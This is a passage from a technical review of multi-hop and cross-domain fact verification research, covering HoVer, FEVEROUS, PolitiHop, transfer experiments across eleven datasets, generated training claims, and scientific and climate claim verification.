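| BERT, gold evidence | 79.8% | 83.5% | 78.6% | 81.2% |
| People, gold evidence | 92.6% | 88.4% | 87.2% | 90.0% |

Evidence raises BERT's accuracy by 17.5 points, and accuracy varies little with the number of hops. The human score equals the 90% agreement between annotators, so it may be close to the best achievable on these labels.

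The training data contains a misleading cue. Claims get longer with each hop, and the share of supported claims falls:

| Hops | Average claim length | Supported, training | Supported, development |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19.0 tokens | 72% | 46% |
| 3 | 24.2 tokens | 54% | 53% |
| 4 | 31.6 tokens | 41% | 49% |

A model can lower its training loss by treating short claims as supported and long ones as unsupported. A model that answered "supported" for two-hop and three-hop claims and "not supported" for four-hop claims would be right on 63.5% of the training claims but only 50.4% of the development claims. This may be why the claim-only BERT does worst on two-hop claims, where the training and development sets differ most. Its overall accuracy of 63.7% must come mostly from other cues, such as odd names or wording.

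Finding the evidence is much harder than judging it. The top 100 documents from a keyword search include all the necessary articles for 80% of supported two-hop claims, but only 39% of three-hop and 16% of four-hop ones. The *HoVer score* counts a claim only if the verdict is right and the system has found at least one relevant sentence from every necessary article. The full BERT system scored 14.9% on the development set and 15.3% on the test set, while people scored 81%.

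A second version of the system got 73.7% of verdicts right, with a HoVer score of 14.5%. So for every 100 claims, it gave about 59 correct verdicts without having all the evidence. Some of these verdicts are legitimate, since one sentence can be enough to show that a claim is false, but verdict accuracy alone is a poor measure of whether a system has followed the chain. On the leaderboard that UNC Chapel Hill and Verisk Analytics maintain for HoVer, a system from Stanford raised the test score to 57.5% in 2021. Its F1 for evidence sentences was 80.4, against 49.5 for the BERT system, so better search accounted for much of the improvement.

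### FEVEROUS, and training on harder claims

*FEVEROUS* has 87,026 claims, with evidence from sentences, table cells or both. Annotators saw four consecutive sentences or a table from Wikipedia. They wrote one claim from that material alone, one that also used other information, and one altered version. The claims average 25 tokens, compared with 9 in FEVER, but most need less multi-hop reasoning than HoVer's. Annotators marked it as the main challenge in only 17% of the training claims that rely on text alone, by Lu and Liu's count.

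FEVEROUS also changes two of FEVER's conventions. Its NEI claims come with the most relevant evidence annotators could find, so nobody has to supply text for them later. Annotators marked a claim as refuted if the evidence made them feel misled by the claim. "Shakira is Canadian" is therefore refuted in FEVEROUS, although it is NEI in FEVER.

Only 5% of FEVEROUS claims are NEI, which is too few for a model to learn the label well. The researchers created more NEI examples by deleting part of the evidence for other claims, which raised RoBERTa's macro-F1 with gold evidence from 0.62 to 0.70. Training on NLI datasets first also helped, though it isn't clear how much. The reported macro-F1 rises from 0.53 to 0.62, but the per-class F1 scores given for the lower result average 0.60, so the real gain may be only about 2 points.

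Lu and Liu trained five models on HoVer and on the text-only part of FEVEROUS, then tested each version on both datasets and on FEVER, with two labels throughout. Their table marks the training set only by the shade of the type, but the in-domain scores match or nearly match those in their main results, which settles which row is which. In the table below, the arrow runs from the training set to the test set:

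| Model | FEVEROUS → FEVEROUS | HoVer → FEVEROUS | HoVer → HoVer | FEVEROUS → HoVer | FEVEROUS → FEVER | HoVer → FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 92.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% | 62.3% | 72.5% | 60.9% |
| T5 | 93.9% | 87.6% | 82.2% | 65.1% | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| RoBERTa-NLI | 91.6% | 86.2% | 84.4% | 61.0% | 60.5% | 77.5% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 94.0% | 86.1% | 80.5% | 60.5% | 84.5% | 69.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 94.4% | 89.0% | 81.0% | 73.3% | 84.3% | 80.9% |

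Lu and Liu conclude that models generalise better after training on the harder dataset, HoVer, and the first four columns support this. Models trained on HoVer score 5 to 11 points lower on FEVEROUS than models trained on FEVEROUS itself, while models trained on FEVEROUS score 8 to 23 points lower on HoVer than those trained on HoVer. The amount of training data can't explain the difference, since both training sets have about 27,000 examples.

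In the FEVER columns, four of the five models score higher after training on FEVEROUS than on HoVer, even though FEVER's claims are the simplest of the three datasets and training on HoVer ought to help most there. The exception, RoBERTa-NLI, appears to be the widely used model already trained on a mix of datasets that included FEVER, in which case its FEVER scores aren't zero-shot. Similarity between datasets seems to matter at least as much as difficulty, and FEVEROUS, which shares several creators with FEVER, resembles it more than HoVer does.

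The labels could also cause the asymmetry between HoVer and FEVEROUS. In FEVEROUS training data, nearly every claim that isn't supported is refuted, so a model can learn to answer "supported" unless something contradicts the claim. That rule fails on every HoVer claim like the one about Bale. A model trained on HoVer learns the stricter rule that all parts of the claim need support, and this rule also rejects FEVEROUS's refuted claims.

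Another difference is that 89% of the multi-hop claims in the FEVEROUS training data are supported, compared with about half of the other claims. A model that learns this pattern will label too many of HoVer's claims as supported. HoVer's training data also included 9,738 examples in which software had altered the facts, while Lu and Liu list none for FEVEROUS. A fairer test of difficulty would use the same labels, with the same share of supported claims at every number of hops.

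Llama-2's performance drops the least when it moves from FEVEROUS to HoVer. Lu and Liu had it write explanations for both the right and the wrong verdict, then trained it to prefer the explanation for the right one. They credit this method for the better transfer, but Llama-2 is about 19 times the size of the next largest model, and they don't report how well it transfers with ordinary fine-tuning.

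### Splitting claims with language models

Instead of training on thousands of multi-hop claims, a system can break each claim into steps. In ProgramFC, by Pan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-Checking Complex Claims with Program-Guided Reasoning*, OpenAI's code model Codex writes a short program for each claim. For the three-hop racing claim, it might go like this:

1. Ask who was Rookie of the Year in CART's 1997 season, and store the answer.
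2. Check that this person races a Ford Fusion in a NASCAR series.
3. Check that the Ford Fusion was introduced for 2006.
4. Return "true" only if both checks succeed.

A smaller language model, FLAN-T5, answers the questions and performs the checks. The system writes five programs per claim and takes a majority vote. Codex received only 20 example programs, and the fine-tuned verifiers in the comparison were also trained on just 20 claims from the target dataset.

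Gong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Noisy Crowd*, also split claims into parts, but added short summaries of the evidence built around the claim's keywords. They used Mixtral, an open-weight language model, without training it further. The table gives macro-F1 with gold evidence. For comparison, the last row shows Lu and Liu's RoBERTa-NLI, which trained on all of HoVer:

| System | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops | FEVEROUS, text only |
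|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiVerS, trained on FEVER, plus 20 examples | 0.689 | 0.599 | 0.557 | 0.860 |
| DeBERTa-v3, trained on FEVER and NLI data, plus 20 examples | 0.772 | 0.660 | 0.605 | 0.920 |
| ProgramFC | 0.757 | 0.685 | 0.668 | 0.927 |
| Mixtral, whole claim | 0.679 | 0.640 | 0.621 | 0.851 |
| Mixtral, claim split and evidence summarised | 0.732 | 0.694 | 0.678 | 0.895 |
| RoBERTa-NLI, trained on HoVer | 0.845 | 0.847 | 0.835 | – |

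DeBERTa's training on FEVER and NLI data transfers very well to FEVEROUS, but on HoVer its advantage shrinks with each additional hop. DeBERTa still beats both claim-splitting methods on two-hop claims. On four-hop claims, where splitting helps most, it scores 0.605, compared with about 0.50 for random guessing.

RoBERTa's scores barely fall with extra hops, so four-hop claims can't be far beyond what a pair classifier can learn. Verifiers trained on simpler claims do badly on four-hop claims mainly because their training data lacks such claims, HoVer's label convention, or both. Some of RoBERTa's lead may also come from cues in the claims' wording, since a BERT model that sees only the claim gets 64% of four-hop verdicts right.

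Splitting a claim can remove the context that identifies its subject. Gong and colleagues give the example of a claim about a coach who worked with the Seattle Seahawks and was employed by the Cleveland Browns. A language model may extract the part "The coach was an employee of the Cleveland Browns", which no longer identifies the coach. When the researchers showed Vicuna, a smaller model, the full claim alongside each part, its macro-F1 on four-hop claims rose from 0.557 to 0.634. On FEVEROUS, the same change lowered its macro-F1 from 0.894 to 0.825. A system that splits claims therefore needs different settings for simple and complex claims.

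The wording of the prompt can also matter. Lu and Liu asked their language models whether the evidence *contradicts* the claim, and counted "yes" as the right answer for all of HoVer's unsupported claims, including NEI claims, for which the literal answer is "no". This mismatch may partly explain why ChatGPT-3.5, with ten examples in the prompt, got only 53.8% of HoVer verdicts right, compared with 73.6% on FEVEROUS.

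HoVer scores from different papers are often not comparable. *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (2025) measures only whether the system found the right passages, not whether its verdicts were correct. *Retrieve-Refine-Calibrate* (2026) reports scores for verdicts based on retrieved evidence, a much harder setting. ProgramFC's four-hop score, for example, drops from 0.668 to 0.577 when it must retrieve the evidence itself.

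Pham, Nguyen and Bui (2025), in *ClaimPKG*, checked HoVer claims against a database of facts from Wikipedia and reported 70.7% accuracy with Llama 3.3. The database lacked many of the necessary facts, so they scored only the 14.3% of claims that their system called supported. The 70.7% is therefore the precision of its "supported" verdicts. Without any evidence, Llama got 66.6% of the same claims right.

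### Political claims with several pieces of evidence

HoVer's claims are artificial and use phrases few people would, such as "the model that Trevor Bayne drives" for a car. *Multi-Hop Fact Checking of Political Claims* (Ostrowski, Arora and colleagues, 2020) introduced PolitiHop, a small dataset of 500 real claims from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, labelled true, half-true or false. The evidence for each claim consists of sentences from PolitiFact's article about it. Only 25% of the claims can be settled with one sentence, a much smaller share than in FEVER.

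Ostrowski and colleagues compared two networks. One is a BERT that makes a prediction from each sentence separately and then takes a weighted average of the predictions. The other, Transformer-XH, adds layers that pass information between sentences. Their macro-F1 scores on the test set were almost the same, at 0.578 and 0.573, although the argument about the racing claim implies that Transformer-XH should do much better. This is probably because the evidence comes from PolitiFact articles, in which a journalist has already combined the facts and often states the conclusion in a single sentence. A claim can therefore need several evidence sentences without requiring the model to chain them.

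The researchers also tested whether training on FEVER first helps Transformer-XH. All the versions below trained on PolitiHop, and two of them trained before that on LIAR-PLUS, a larger set of PolitiFact claims. The joint score is calculated like the FEVER score:

| Training data | Development macro-F1 | Test macro-F1 | Test joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiHop | 0.611 | 0.433 | 23.5% |
| LIAR-PLUS, PolitiHop | 0.646 | 0.573 | 24.5% |
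| FEVER, LIAR-PLUS, PolitiHop | 0.486 | 0.599 | 21.5% |

Ostrowski and colleagues conclude that training on FEVER doesn't help, but the results are too noisy to be sure. Training on FEVER lowers macro-F1 by 16 points on the development set but raises it slightly on the test set. The test set has only 200 claims, 149 of them false, so a few verdicts on the rarer labels can change macro-F1 a lot. The 3-point drop in the joint score amounts to six claims.

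Training on LIAR-PLUS raises test macro-F1 by 14 points, and BERT gains 13 points from it. LIAR-PLUS claims come from the same site as PolitiHop's and use similar language, whereas FEVER differs in vocabulary, labels and the amount of evidence per claim. The researchers didn't try training on HoVer, so their results don't show whether training on chains of Wikipedia articles would help a model verify political claims.

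## Training on one dataset and testing on ten others

PolitiHop is a single small dataset, so results on it can't show how well FEVER training transfers in general. In 2023, Pan and colleagues ran a much broader test with eleven dataset versions. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on one at a time and scored each resulting verifier on the other ten. They gave the verifiers the evidence instead of having them retrieve it.

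### The eleven dataset versions

The versions come from eight datasets. FEVER, SciFact and Climate-FEVER appear twice, once with short evidence, usually a sentence or two, and once with longer evidence, such as a whole paragraph or abstract. The researchers left out HoVer because they considered its evidence too coarse.

| Dataset | Source of the claims | Evidence | Training examples | Supported / refuted / NEI |
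|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Annotators | Wikipedia sentences, or the paragraph | 145,327 | 52 / 22 / 26% |
| VitaminC | Annotators | Wikipedia sentence | 370,653 | 50 / 35 / 15% |
| FoolMeTwice | Players of an online game | Wikipedia sentences | 10,419 | 49 / 51 / –% |
| SciFact | Scientific experts | Sentences from an abstract, or all of it | 868 | 43 / 22 / 35% |
| Climate-FEVER | The internet | One Wikipedia sentence | 6,140 | 25 / 11 / 64% |
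| Climate-FEVER, long | The internet | All of a claim's sentences together | 1,103 | 47 / 19 / 34% |
| PubHealth | Fact-checking and news sites | Journalists' explanations | 8,370 | 60 / 36 / 4% |
| COVID-Fact | A Reddit forum | Sentences | 3,268 | 32 / 68 / –% |
| FAVIQ | Users' questions | Wikipedia paragraph | 17,008 | 50 / 50 / –% |

Pan and colleagues class the claims in the first three datasets as artificial and the rest as natural. The label "natural" is loose, since only two of those datasets, Climate-FEVER and PubHealth, consist of claims more or less as people made them. Experts wrote SciFact's claims for the dataset, and FAVIQ's claims are rewritten questions. COVID-Fact's true claims come from Reddit, but software generated the false ones, as *GraphCheck* (2025) notes.

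### Results with three labels

Five of the datasets use all three verdicts. The table shows macro-F1, multiplied by 100, for the versions with short evidence. The last row is the best score that a verifier could get by giving the same answer every time, calculated from each test set's label mix:

| Trained on | FEVER | VitaminC | SciFact | Climate-FEVER | PubHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | – | 62.11 | 56.15 | 48.70 | 21.61 |
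| VitaminC | 65.32 | – | 50.55 | 44.40 | 21.97 |
| SciFact | 24.50 | 29.22 | – | 32.50 | 4.49 |
| The target itself | 89.28 | 86.76 | 54.27 | 62.54 | 72.10 |
| Constant answer | 16.7 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 26.0 | 25.0 |

Pan and colleagues report that the best zero-shot score for a target is on average 20.8% lower, in relative terms, than its in-domain score. On Climate-FEVER, for example, the score falls from 62.54 to 48.70, a drop of 22%. The drop varies widely between targets. It is 70% on PubHealth, while SciFact shows no drop. The average slightly understates how much performance falls on a different dataset, because for three of the eight targets the best source was the other version of the same dataset. Without those pairings, the average drop is about 24%.

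The most surprising result is in the SciFact column. A verifier trained on FEVER, with no scientific claims, scored 56.15, while one trained on SciFact's own 868 examples scored 54.27. But 54.27 seems low for a verifier trained on SciFact. Its F1 was only 18 for refuted claims and 62 for supported ones. Kumar (2026), in *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification*, trained a smaller encoder on 1,008 SciFact examples and got F1 scores of 76 and 87. That encoder had seen biomedical papers in pre-training, and Kumar's NEI claims came with empty evidence, which made them impossible to confuse with the rest. Even so, SciFact's training data can evidently produce a much better verifier than the one that scored 54.27.

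Verifiers trained on FEVER transfer better to SciFact and Climate-FEVER than those trained on VitaminC, whether the evidence is short or long, and the two do about equally well on PubHealth. VitaminC has two and a half times as many training examples as FEVER, and its contrastive pairs make verifiers much harder to fool. But learning to notice small changes in the evidence apparently does not prepare a verifier for new subjects and kinds of text.

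### PubHealth and the two-label tests

On PubHealth, the FEVER-trained verifier has a macro-F1 of 21.61, while one that always answered "supported" would score 25. The FEVER-trained verifier may still have learned something useful. Only about 41 of PubHealth's 1,050 test claims are NEI, but F1 on NEI counts for a third of macro-F1. A verifier that often answers NEI, as FEVER training encourages, gets nearly all of those answers wrong and misses many supported and refuted claims.

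Pan and colleagues repeated the experiment with only supported and refuted claims, which also let them add the three two-label datasets. The table shows macro-F1 on the five natural datasets, again with short evidence where there is a choice:

| Trained on | SciFact | Climate-FEVER | PubHealth | COVID-Fact | FAVIQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 87.37 | 80.21 | 58.25 | 63.99 | 61.64 |
| VitaminC | 69.31 | 54.59 | 55.32 | 70.32 | 62.98 |
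| FoolMeTwice | 84.19 | 78.24 | 56.81 | 58.68 | 59.23 |
| PubHealth | 71.01 | 61.78 | – | 40.95 | 50.89 |
| COVID-Fact | 76.29 | 51.71 | 60.06 | – | 46.93 |
| FAVIQ | 52.64 | 60.49 | 40.15 | 50.25 | – |

With two labels, the FEVER-trained model's score on PubHealth rises to 58.25, well above the 38.5 for always answering "supported". Its scores on SciFact and Climate-FEVER rise by more than 30 points. Scores are generally higher with two labels, but a rise this large suggests that most of the three-label errors involved NEI. The model can usually tell whether a scientific abstract supports or refutes a claim, but it has more trouble deciding whether the abstract has enough evidence to judge the claim.

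PubHealth remains hard to transfer to even with two labels. Its evidence is unusual, since it consists of a fact-checker's reasoning or a summary of a news story. Its in-domain score of 72.10 may also partly reflect a shortcut. *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims* (Kotonya and Toni, 2020) reports that 4,103 of the 6,176 true claims are headlines from the Associated Press and Reuters, and that the dataset includes no false headlines from either agency. A verifier trained on PubHealth, unlike one trained on FEVER, can therefore learn to label claims written like news headlines as supported.

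The gap between FEVER and VitaminC is also wider with two labels, at 18 points on SciFact and 26 on Climate-FEVER, so the treatment of NEI claims can't be the reason for it. VitaminC does better on COVID-Fact, possibly because many VitaminC claims are about COVID-19 and because COVID-Fact's false claims are altered versions of true ones, much like VitaminC's pairs. Pan and colleagues report one score for each pairing and no range over repeated runs, so some of these gaps could be partly due to chance.

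### Do artificial claims transfer better?

Averaged over all pairings, three-label scores fall by 36.9% from the in-domain level when verifiers trained on artificial claims are tested on natural ones. They fall by 56% when verifiers are trained on one natural dataset and tested on another, and by 72% when they are trained on natural claims and tested on artificial ones. Leaving out PubHealth as a test set reduces the first two figures to 24% and 41%. Training on artificial claims still gives the smaller drop, so PubHealth's label mix doesn't explain the pattern. In the two-label results, an artificial dataset is also the best training source for six of the seven natural versions.

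This contradicts the expectation that verifiers learn more about real claims from other real claims. Pan and colleagues also ran RoBERTa, before any fine-tuning, on about 82,000 claim-evidence pairs and plotted the vectors it produced. The natural datasets formed separate clusters, well away from FEVER and the other artificial datasets, yet FEVER transferred to them better than they did to each other.

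The difference may instead come from dataset size, because most of the artificial datasets are far larger. Some of the natural datasets were too small for RoBERTa to learn much from. In the two-label tests on FEVER, where giving every claim the same label scores 33.3, the two verifiers trained on SciFact scored 33.6 and the one trained on Climate-FEVER's long evidence scored 33.7. These low scores pull down the average for natural claims.

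To separate size from the type of claim, Pan and colleagues cut every training set to 800 examples. Natural claims then transferred to other natural claims slightly better than artificial ones did, and the researchers concluded that size contributes a lot to FEVER's success. The scores don't justify a conclusion either way:

| Trained on 800 examples from | VitaminC | SciFact | Climate-FEVER | PubHealth |
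|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 22.20 | 19.64 | 13.66 | 24.57 |
| VitaminC | – | 20.04 | 13.78 | 24.98 |
| Nothing: always "supported" | 22.2 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 25.0 |

Both verifiers appear to answer "supported" almost every time. The verifier trained on Climate-FEVER scores about the same on all four of its targets as it would by always answering "NEI". So 12 of the 20 transfer scores between datasets with short evidence look like the result of giving one constant answer, and the comparison depends mostly on how common that answer is in the target dataset. The verifier trained on 800 FEVER examples scored 16.68 even on FEVER itself, where a constant answer gets 16.67.

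A failure this complete probably comes from the training procedure. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, reproduced it by fine-tuning BERT-large on 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, with 25 random seeds per dataset. After three passes over the data, many of the models did no better than always giving the most common answer. With as many training steps as for the full dataset, only one of the 75 runs failed. In failed runs, the gradients reaching the lower layers shrink almost to nothing early in training, so those layers hardly change. RoBERTa-large showed the same pattern. Three passes over 800 examples in batches of 16 would be 150 steps. A fair test of size would train every verifier for the same, larger number of steps and repeat each run with several seeds.

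In a separate experiment, Pan and colleagues trained verifiers on random subsets of FEVER, each about six times as large as the target's own training set. With roughly 5,000 FEVER examples, the score on SciFact was 47.57, compared with 56.15 for all of FEVER. With roughly 37,000, the score on Climate-FEVER was 45.64, compared with 48.70 for all of FEVER. More data helps, but most of the benefit comes from the first few thousand examples.

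FoolMeTwice has about a tenth as many supported and refuted examples as FEVER, yet models trained on it have two-label scores only 1 to 6 points lower on the natural datasets. They also score higher than models trained on PubHealth or FAVIQ on every natural test dataset they share. PubHealth is nearly as large as FoolMeTwice and FAVIQ is larger, so size can't fully explain the results. The quality of the evidence may matter more than who wrote the claims. FoolMeTwice pairs each claim with a few relevant sentences, while FAVIQ supplies a whole paragraph and PubHealth supplies a journalist's account of the verdict.

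### Sentences or whole documents

The two versions of FEVER have the same claims, but the evidence is sentences in one (36 tokens on average) and paragraphs in the other (369 tokens). Training on the sentence version gives better results on all six of the other three-label targets, even those with long evidence. On SciFact with whole abstracts, for example, a model trained on the sentence version scores 44.98, and one trained on the paragraph version scores 22.09.

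A likely reason is that a label on a whole paragraph is less specific. It can mark a claim as refuted, but it doesn't identify the sentence that refutes it. But much of the difference seems to come from NEI. Over the six targets, the short version leads by an average of 19 points with three labels and only 6 with two. A verifier trained on paragraphs that are mostly irrelevant to the claim may learn that irrelevant text usually surrounds the evidence, and then misjudge texts that contain no evidence.

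Pan and colleagues conclude that sentence evidence trains better verifiers in general, but Climate-FEVER and SciFact support this less strongly than FEVER does. Climate-FEVER's sentences transfer better than its combined evidence on five of six targets, though on one of them by only 0.01. They also provide more than five times as many training examples, because each sentence has its own label. SciFact has 868 examples in both versions, and its whole abstracts transfer better than its sentences on four of six targets. The verifiers trained on SciFact are too weak for this result to be strong evidence, so the conclusion depends mainly on FEVER.

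Longer evidence also lowers in-domain scores. The loss is small for FEVER (89.28 to 85.58) and SciFact (54.27 to 52.25), but large for Climate-FEVER (62.54 to 44.61). Climate-FEVER's combined evidence can contain sentences that contradict each other, so the verifier must weigh them as well as find the relevant one. The smaller training set probably contributes too.

### Refuted claims

Pan and colleagues also broke the scores down by label. In zero-shot tests, refuted claims had the lowest average F1 on all eight three-label versions. They describe the in-domain results in nearly the same way, but refuted claims scored lowest in-domain on only four versions, those of SciFact and Climate-FEVER. On FEVER, VitaminC and PubHealth, NEI had the lowest in-domain score.

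Refuted claims are rare in several of the test sets, and rare labels tend to have low F1 scores. That isn't the full explanation, because FEVER's test set has equal numbers of each label and refuted still has the lowest average F1 there, at 28, compared with 43 for supported and 44 for NEI. Refuted is also the rarest label in the training data of FEVER, SciFact and Climate-FEVER, so verifiers may learn to predict it too rarely. The boundary between refuted and NEI also differs between datasets, as the "Shakira is Canadian" example showed.

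Kumar's results with newer models suggest that refuted claims aren't inherently harder. After fine-tuning on 1,008 examples from another health dataset, Mistral-7B, a small language model, had an F1 on SciFact of 78 for supported claims, 74 for NEI and 56 for refuted claims. GPT-4o, with no fine-tuning, did best on refuted claims, at 88. The weakness on refuted claims therefore seems to come from fine-tuning on one dataset and testing on another.

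### Adding 150 examples from the target

In the few-shot tests, Pan and colleagues took a trained verifier and fine-tuned it further on 150 examples from the target, 50 for each label. "Long" and "short" refer to the evidence:

| Training data | Climate-FEVER, long | Climate-FEVER, short | SciFact, long | SciFact, short | PubHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER only | 44.98 | 48.70 | 44.98 | 56.15 | 21.61 |
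| 150 target examples only | 22.74 | 10.75 | 17.24 | 33.38 | 43.62 |
| FEVER, then 150 examples | 55.13 | 51.84 | 66.12 | 76.39 | 40.90 |
| VitaminC, then 150 examples | 50.41 | 49.80 | 58.27 | 68.59 | 37.84 |
| All target training data | 44.61 | 62.54 | 52.25 | 54.27 | 72.10 |

On SciFact, training on 150 examples raises the FEVER-trained verifier's score from 56.15 to 76.39. A gain of 20 points from so little data suggests that the verifier could already compare claims with scientific evidence fairly well and mainly needed to learn SciFact's criteria for each label. On Climate-FEVER with single sentences, the gain is only 3 points.

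In Pan and colleagues' results, training on another dataset first beats using the 150 examples alone on four of the five targets, although they write that it does so on all five. The exception is PubHealth, where the 150 examples alone give 43.62, more than they give after training on FEVER or VitaminC. Training on Wikipedia claims first seems to lower the score there, at least when only 150 examples are available to correct it.

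The advantage on the other four targets may also be exaggerated. The score of 17.24 on SciFact's abstracts is what a verifier would get by always answering "NEI", so that run probably failed in the way Mosbach and colleagues describe. A verifier that starts from FEVER already has a working output layer and doesn't face the same risk. With more training steps, verifiers trained only on the 150 examples might have scored higher.

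### Encoders pre-trained on scientific text

An encoder pre-trained on scientific papers might transfer better to scientific claims. Pan and colleagues compared BERT with BioBERT, which was further pre-trained on biology papers, and SciBERT, which was pre-trained on scholarly papers. They fine-tuned each on FEVER and VitaminC and tested it on Climate-FEVER, SciFact and PubHealth. The average macro-F1 was 29.2 for BERT, 35.4 for BioBERT and 32.9 for SciBERT.

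More than half of BioBERT's gain comes from the verifiers trained on FEVER paragraphs, which did very badly with BERT. When trained on FEVER sentences, the better training set, BioBERT beat BERT on climate and health claims but scored slightly lower on SciFact (38.36 against 39.72), where a model pre-trained on biology ought to have its clearest advantage. After training on VitaminC, however, BioBERT scored higher than BERT on SciFact (50.71 against 45.51).

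RoBERTa-large, which had no special scientific pre-training, scored 56.15 on SciFact after training on the same FEVER sentences. It beat both scientific encoders, BioBERT and SciBERT, on every target except PubHealth. After training on 150 SciFact examples, it reached 76.39, while the best score for either scientific encoder was 61.62. RoBERTa-large is a bigger model with a better pre-training procedure, which apparently mattered more than pre-training on scientific text.

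### Generated training claims

The other remedy in the study is to produce training claims for the target automatically:

1. The researchers train BART, a language model that turns one text into another, on FEVER. It receives a verdict, the names in a claim and the evidence, and learns to write the claim.
2. For each piece of evidence in the target dataset, BART receives a verdict and a randomly chosen name from the evidence. It writes six claims per piece, for different combinations of the two.
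3. RoBERTa-large trains on the generated claims, with the requested verdicts as labels.

*Zero-shot Fact Verification by Claim Generation* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced an earlier method of this kind, which raised RoBERTa's F1 from 50 to 77 with no human-written training claims. It helped as much as 2,000 human-made examples. The newer version tries to do the same for specialised subjects. It needs no labelled claims from the target, but it uses the target's evidence, which people have already selected.

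| Training data | Climate-FEVER, long | Climate-FEVER, short | SciFact, long | SciFact, short | PubHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of FEVER | 44.98 | 48.70 | 44.98 | 56.15 | 21.61 |
| Part of FEVER, same size as the generated data | 37.14 | 45.64 | 32.42 | 47.57 | 20.69 |
| Generated claims | 46.51 | 51.67 | 47.80 | 54.63 | 69.82 |

Pan and colleagues report that training on generated claims gives an average improvement of 24.9% over training on all of FEVER. PubHealth accounts for 48.2 of the 54.0 points gained across the five targets. The average gain on the other four is 1.5 points, and on SciFact with short evidence the generated claims do slightly worse than FEVER. Compared with an equal amount of FEVER data, they do better on every target, by 6 to 15 points outside PubHealth. Generated claims are therefore a good choice when the number of training examples is fixed, but for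 most targets they offer little improvement over the full FEVER dataset.

The PubHealth result is hard to explain. The researchers suggest that the generated data helps by providing enough NEI claims, which PubHealth's own training set lacks. But FEVER has plenty of NEI claims, so a shortage of them can't be why the FEVER-trained verifier scored 21.61. That verifier's handling of NEI isn't its only problem, because it scored just 58.25 when the test had no NEI claims. Training on the generated claims may have taught RoBERTa to read journalists' explanations, but it is surprising that this brought the model within 3 points of a verifier trained on PubHealth's real claims. The result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

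BART also often generates claims that don't match their intended labels. Two experts checked 90 generated claims for each of four datasets and found that around 30% had the wrong label, most often because a claim meant to be refuted was NEI or the reverse. About 5% were incomplete or unreadable, and most of the rest were short and simple.

These wrong labels may explain why the generated claims are a poor starting point for few-shot training. After training on 150 SciFact examples, the verifier first trained on generated claims reached only 59.00, compared with 76.39 for the one first trained on all of FEVER and 77.41 for the one first trained on the smaller part of FEVER. Someone with 150 labelled examples from a new field would probably do better to start from a few thousand FEVER claims than from generated ones.

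### Larger models since

Pan and colleagues did not test large language models because they considered them too expensive. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned a verifier on FEVER using Llama-3.1-8B, which is more than 20 times the size of RoBERTa-large. Its two-label accuracy was about 3 points higher than RoBERTa's macro-F1 on SciFact and about 4 points higher on Climate-FEVER. The two measures are not directly comparable, but the larger model seems to have improved transfer only modestly.

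Llama also had to name the sentences that justified its verdict, and this ability transferred much less well. On FEVER, Llama gave the correct verdict but named none of the annotated evidence sentences for only 2% of claims. The figure was 21% on SciFact and 23% on Climate-FEVER. Part of the problem was that FEVER's evidence lists are incomplete. When Llama trained on lists that other language models had expanded, the SciFact figure fell to 5%.

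Other results with language models depend on the dataset in a similar way. *SciClaims* (2025) reports that verifiers fine-tuned on each target beat a prompted language model by a wide margin on FEVER, but by much less on SciFact and Climate-FEVER. One would expect this if much of what a verifier learns from training on FEVER is the dataset's conventions. Fine-tuning can still help on unfamiliar data. The 8-billion-parameter verifier in *Reasoning-CV* beat GPT-4o on SciFact without having trained on it.

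Success on one specialised dataset still doesn't reliably predict success on another. Usmanova and colleagues tested SANCTUARY, the runner-up in a 2025 fact-checking competition, on scientific claims from two sources, with the system finding its own evidence. Its macro-F1 was 70 on SciFact's expert-written claims but only 31 on ClimateCheck's social-media claims, slightly below the 33 that random guessing scored.

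## Scientific, health and climate claims

Labelling scientific claims takes experts, so the datasets are small and many verifiers for science are first trained on FEVER. *Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduced SciFact, a set of about 1,400 claims to check against the abstracts of biomedical papers. Experts took sentences in which one paper cites another, rewrote them as short claims about a single finding, and negated some to get false ones. For example, one claim is that errors in giving drugs through a peripheral IV line are most common with bolus doses, and the abstract that supports it includes the sentence "Most errors occurred when giving bolus doses".

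In *CLIMATE-FEVER*, Diggelmann, Boyd-Graber and Bulian (2020) applied FEVER's method to climate claims from the internet, and found this hard even with climate scientists helping. The dataset pairs each of its 1,535 claims with five Wikipedia sentences. A claim's overall verdict is the majority verdict on its five sentences, according to *Automatic Claim Review for Climate Science via Explanation Generation* (2021). Usmanova and colleagues note that a verifier has to combine two Wikipedia passages to confirm one of the claims, that the Arctic is warming twice as fast as the global average.

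### What a Wikipedia-trained verifier lacks

In the IV example, the evidence sentence doesn't mention IV lines. An earlier sentence in the abstract says the study is about errors with "intravenous drugs", so verifying the claim requires knowing that IV means intravenous and connecting the two sentences. Differences in wording also cause problems. In examples from Usmanova and colleagues, a SciFact claim has "inhibits" where the abstract has "suppresses", or "regulates" where it has "modulates". Even readers who know the subject could disagree about whether modulating inflammation counts as regulating it.

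The verdict on a real climate claim can also depend on what the claim implies. One Climate-FEVER claim is that CO₂ levels were higher in some pre-industrial eras. The Wikipedia passage is accurate but doesn't address the claim's implication that today's warming is natural. The dataset's label is NEI, a model answered "refuted", and Usmanova and colleagues consider the case debatable because the guidelines don't settle it. Training on FEVER's claims about films and places does little to prepare a model for claims with such implications.

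Wadden, Lo and colleagues (2021) found in *MULTIVERS* that 46 of 128 SciFact pairs had evidence sentences that made sense only in the context of the rest of the abstract.

### Reading the whole abstract

Earlier systems for SciFact picked out evidence sentences first and then based the verdict on those. MultiVerS reverses the order:

1. It joins the claim, the abstract's title and all its sentences in one sequence, with a marker after each sentence. The encoder is Longformer, which accepts longer inputs than BERT's 512 tokens. About 27% of SciFact's pairs exceed that limit.
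2. From the vector at the start of the sequence, it computes probabilities for the three verdicts.
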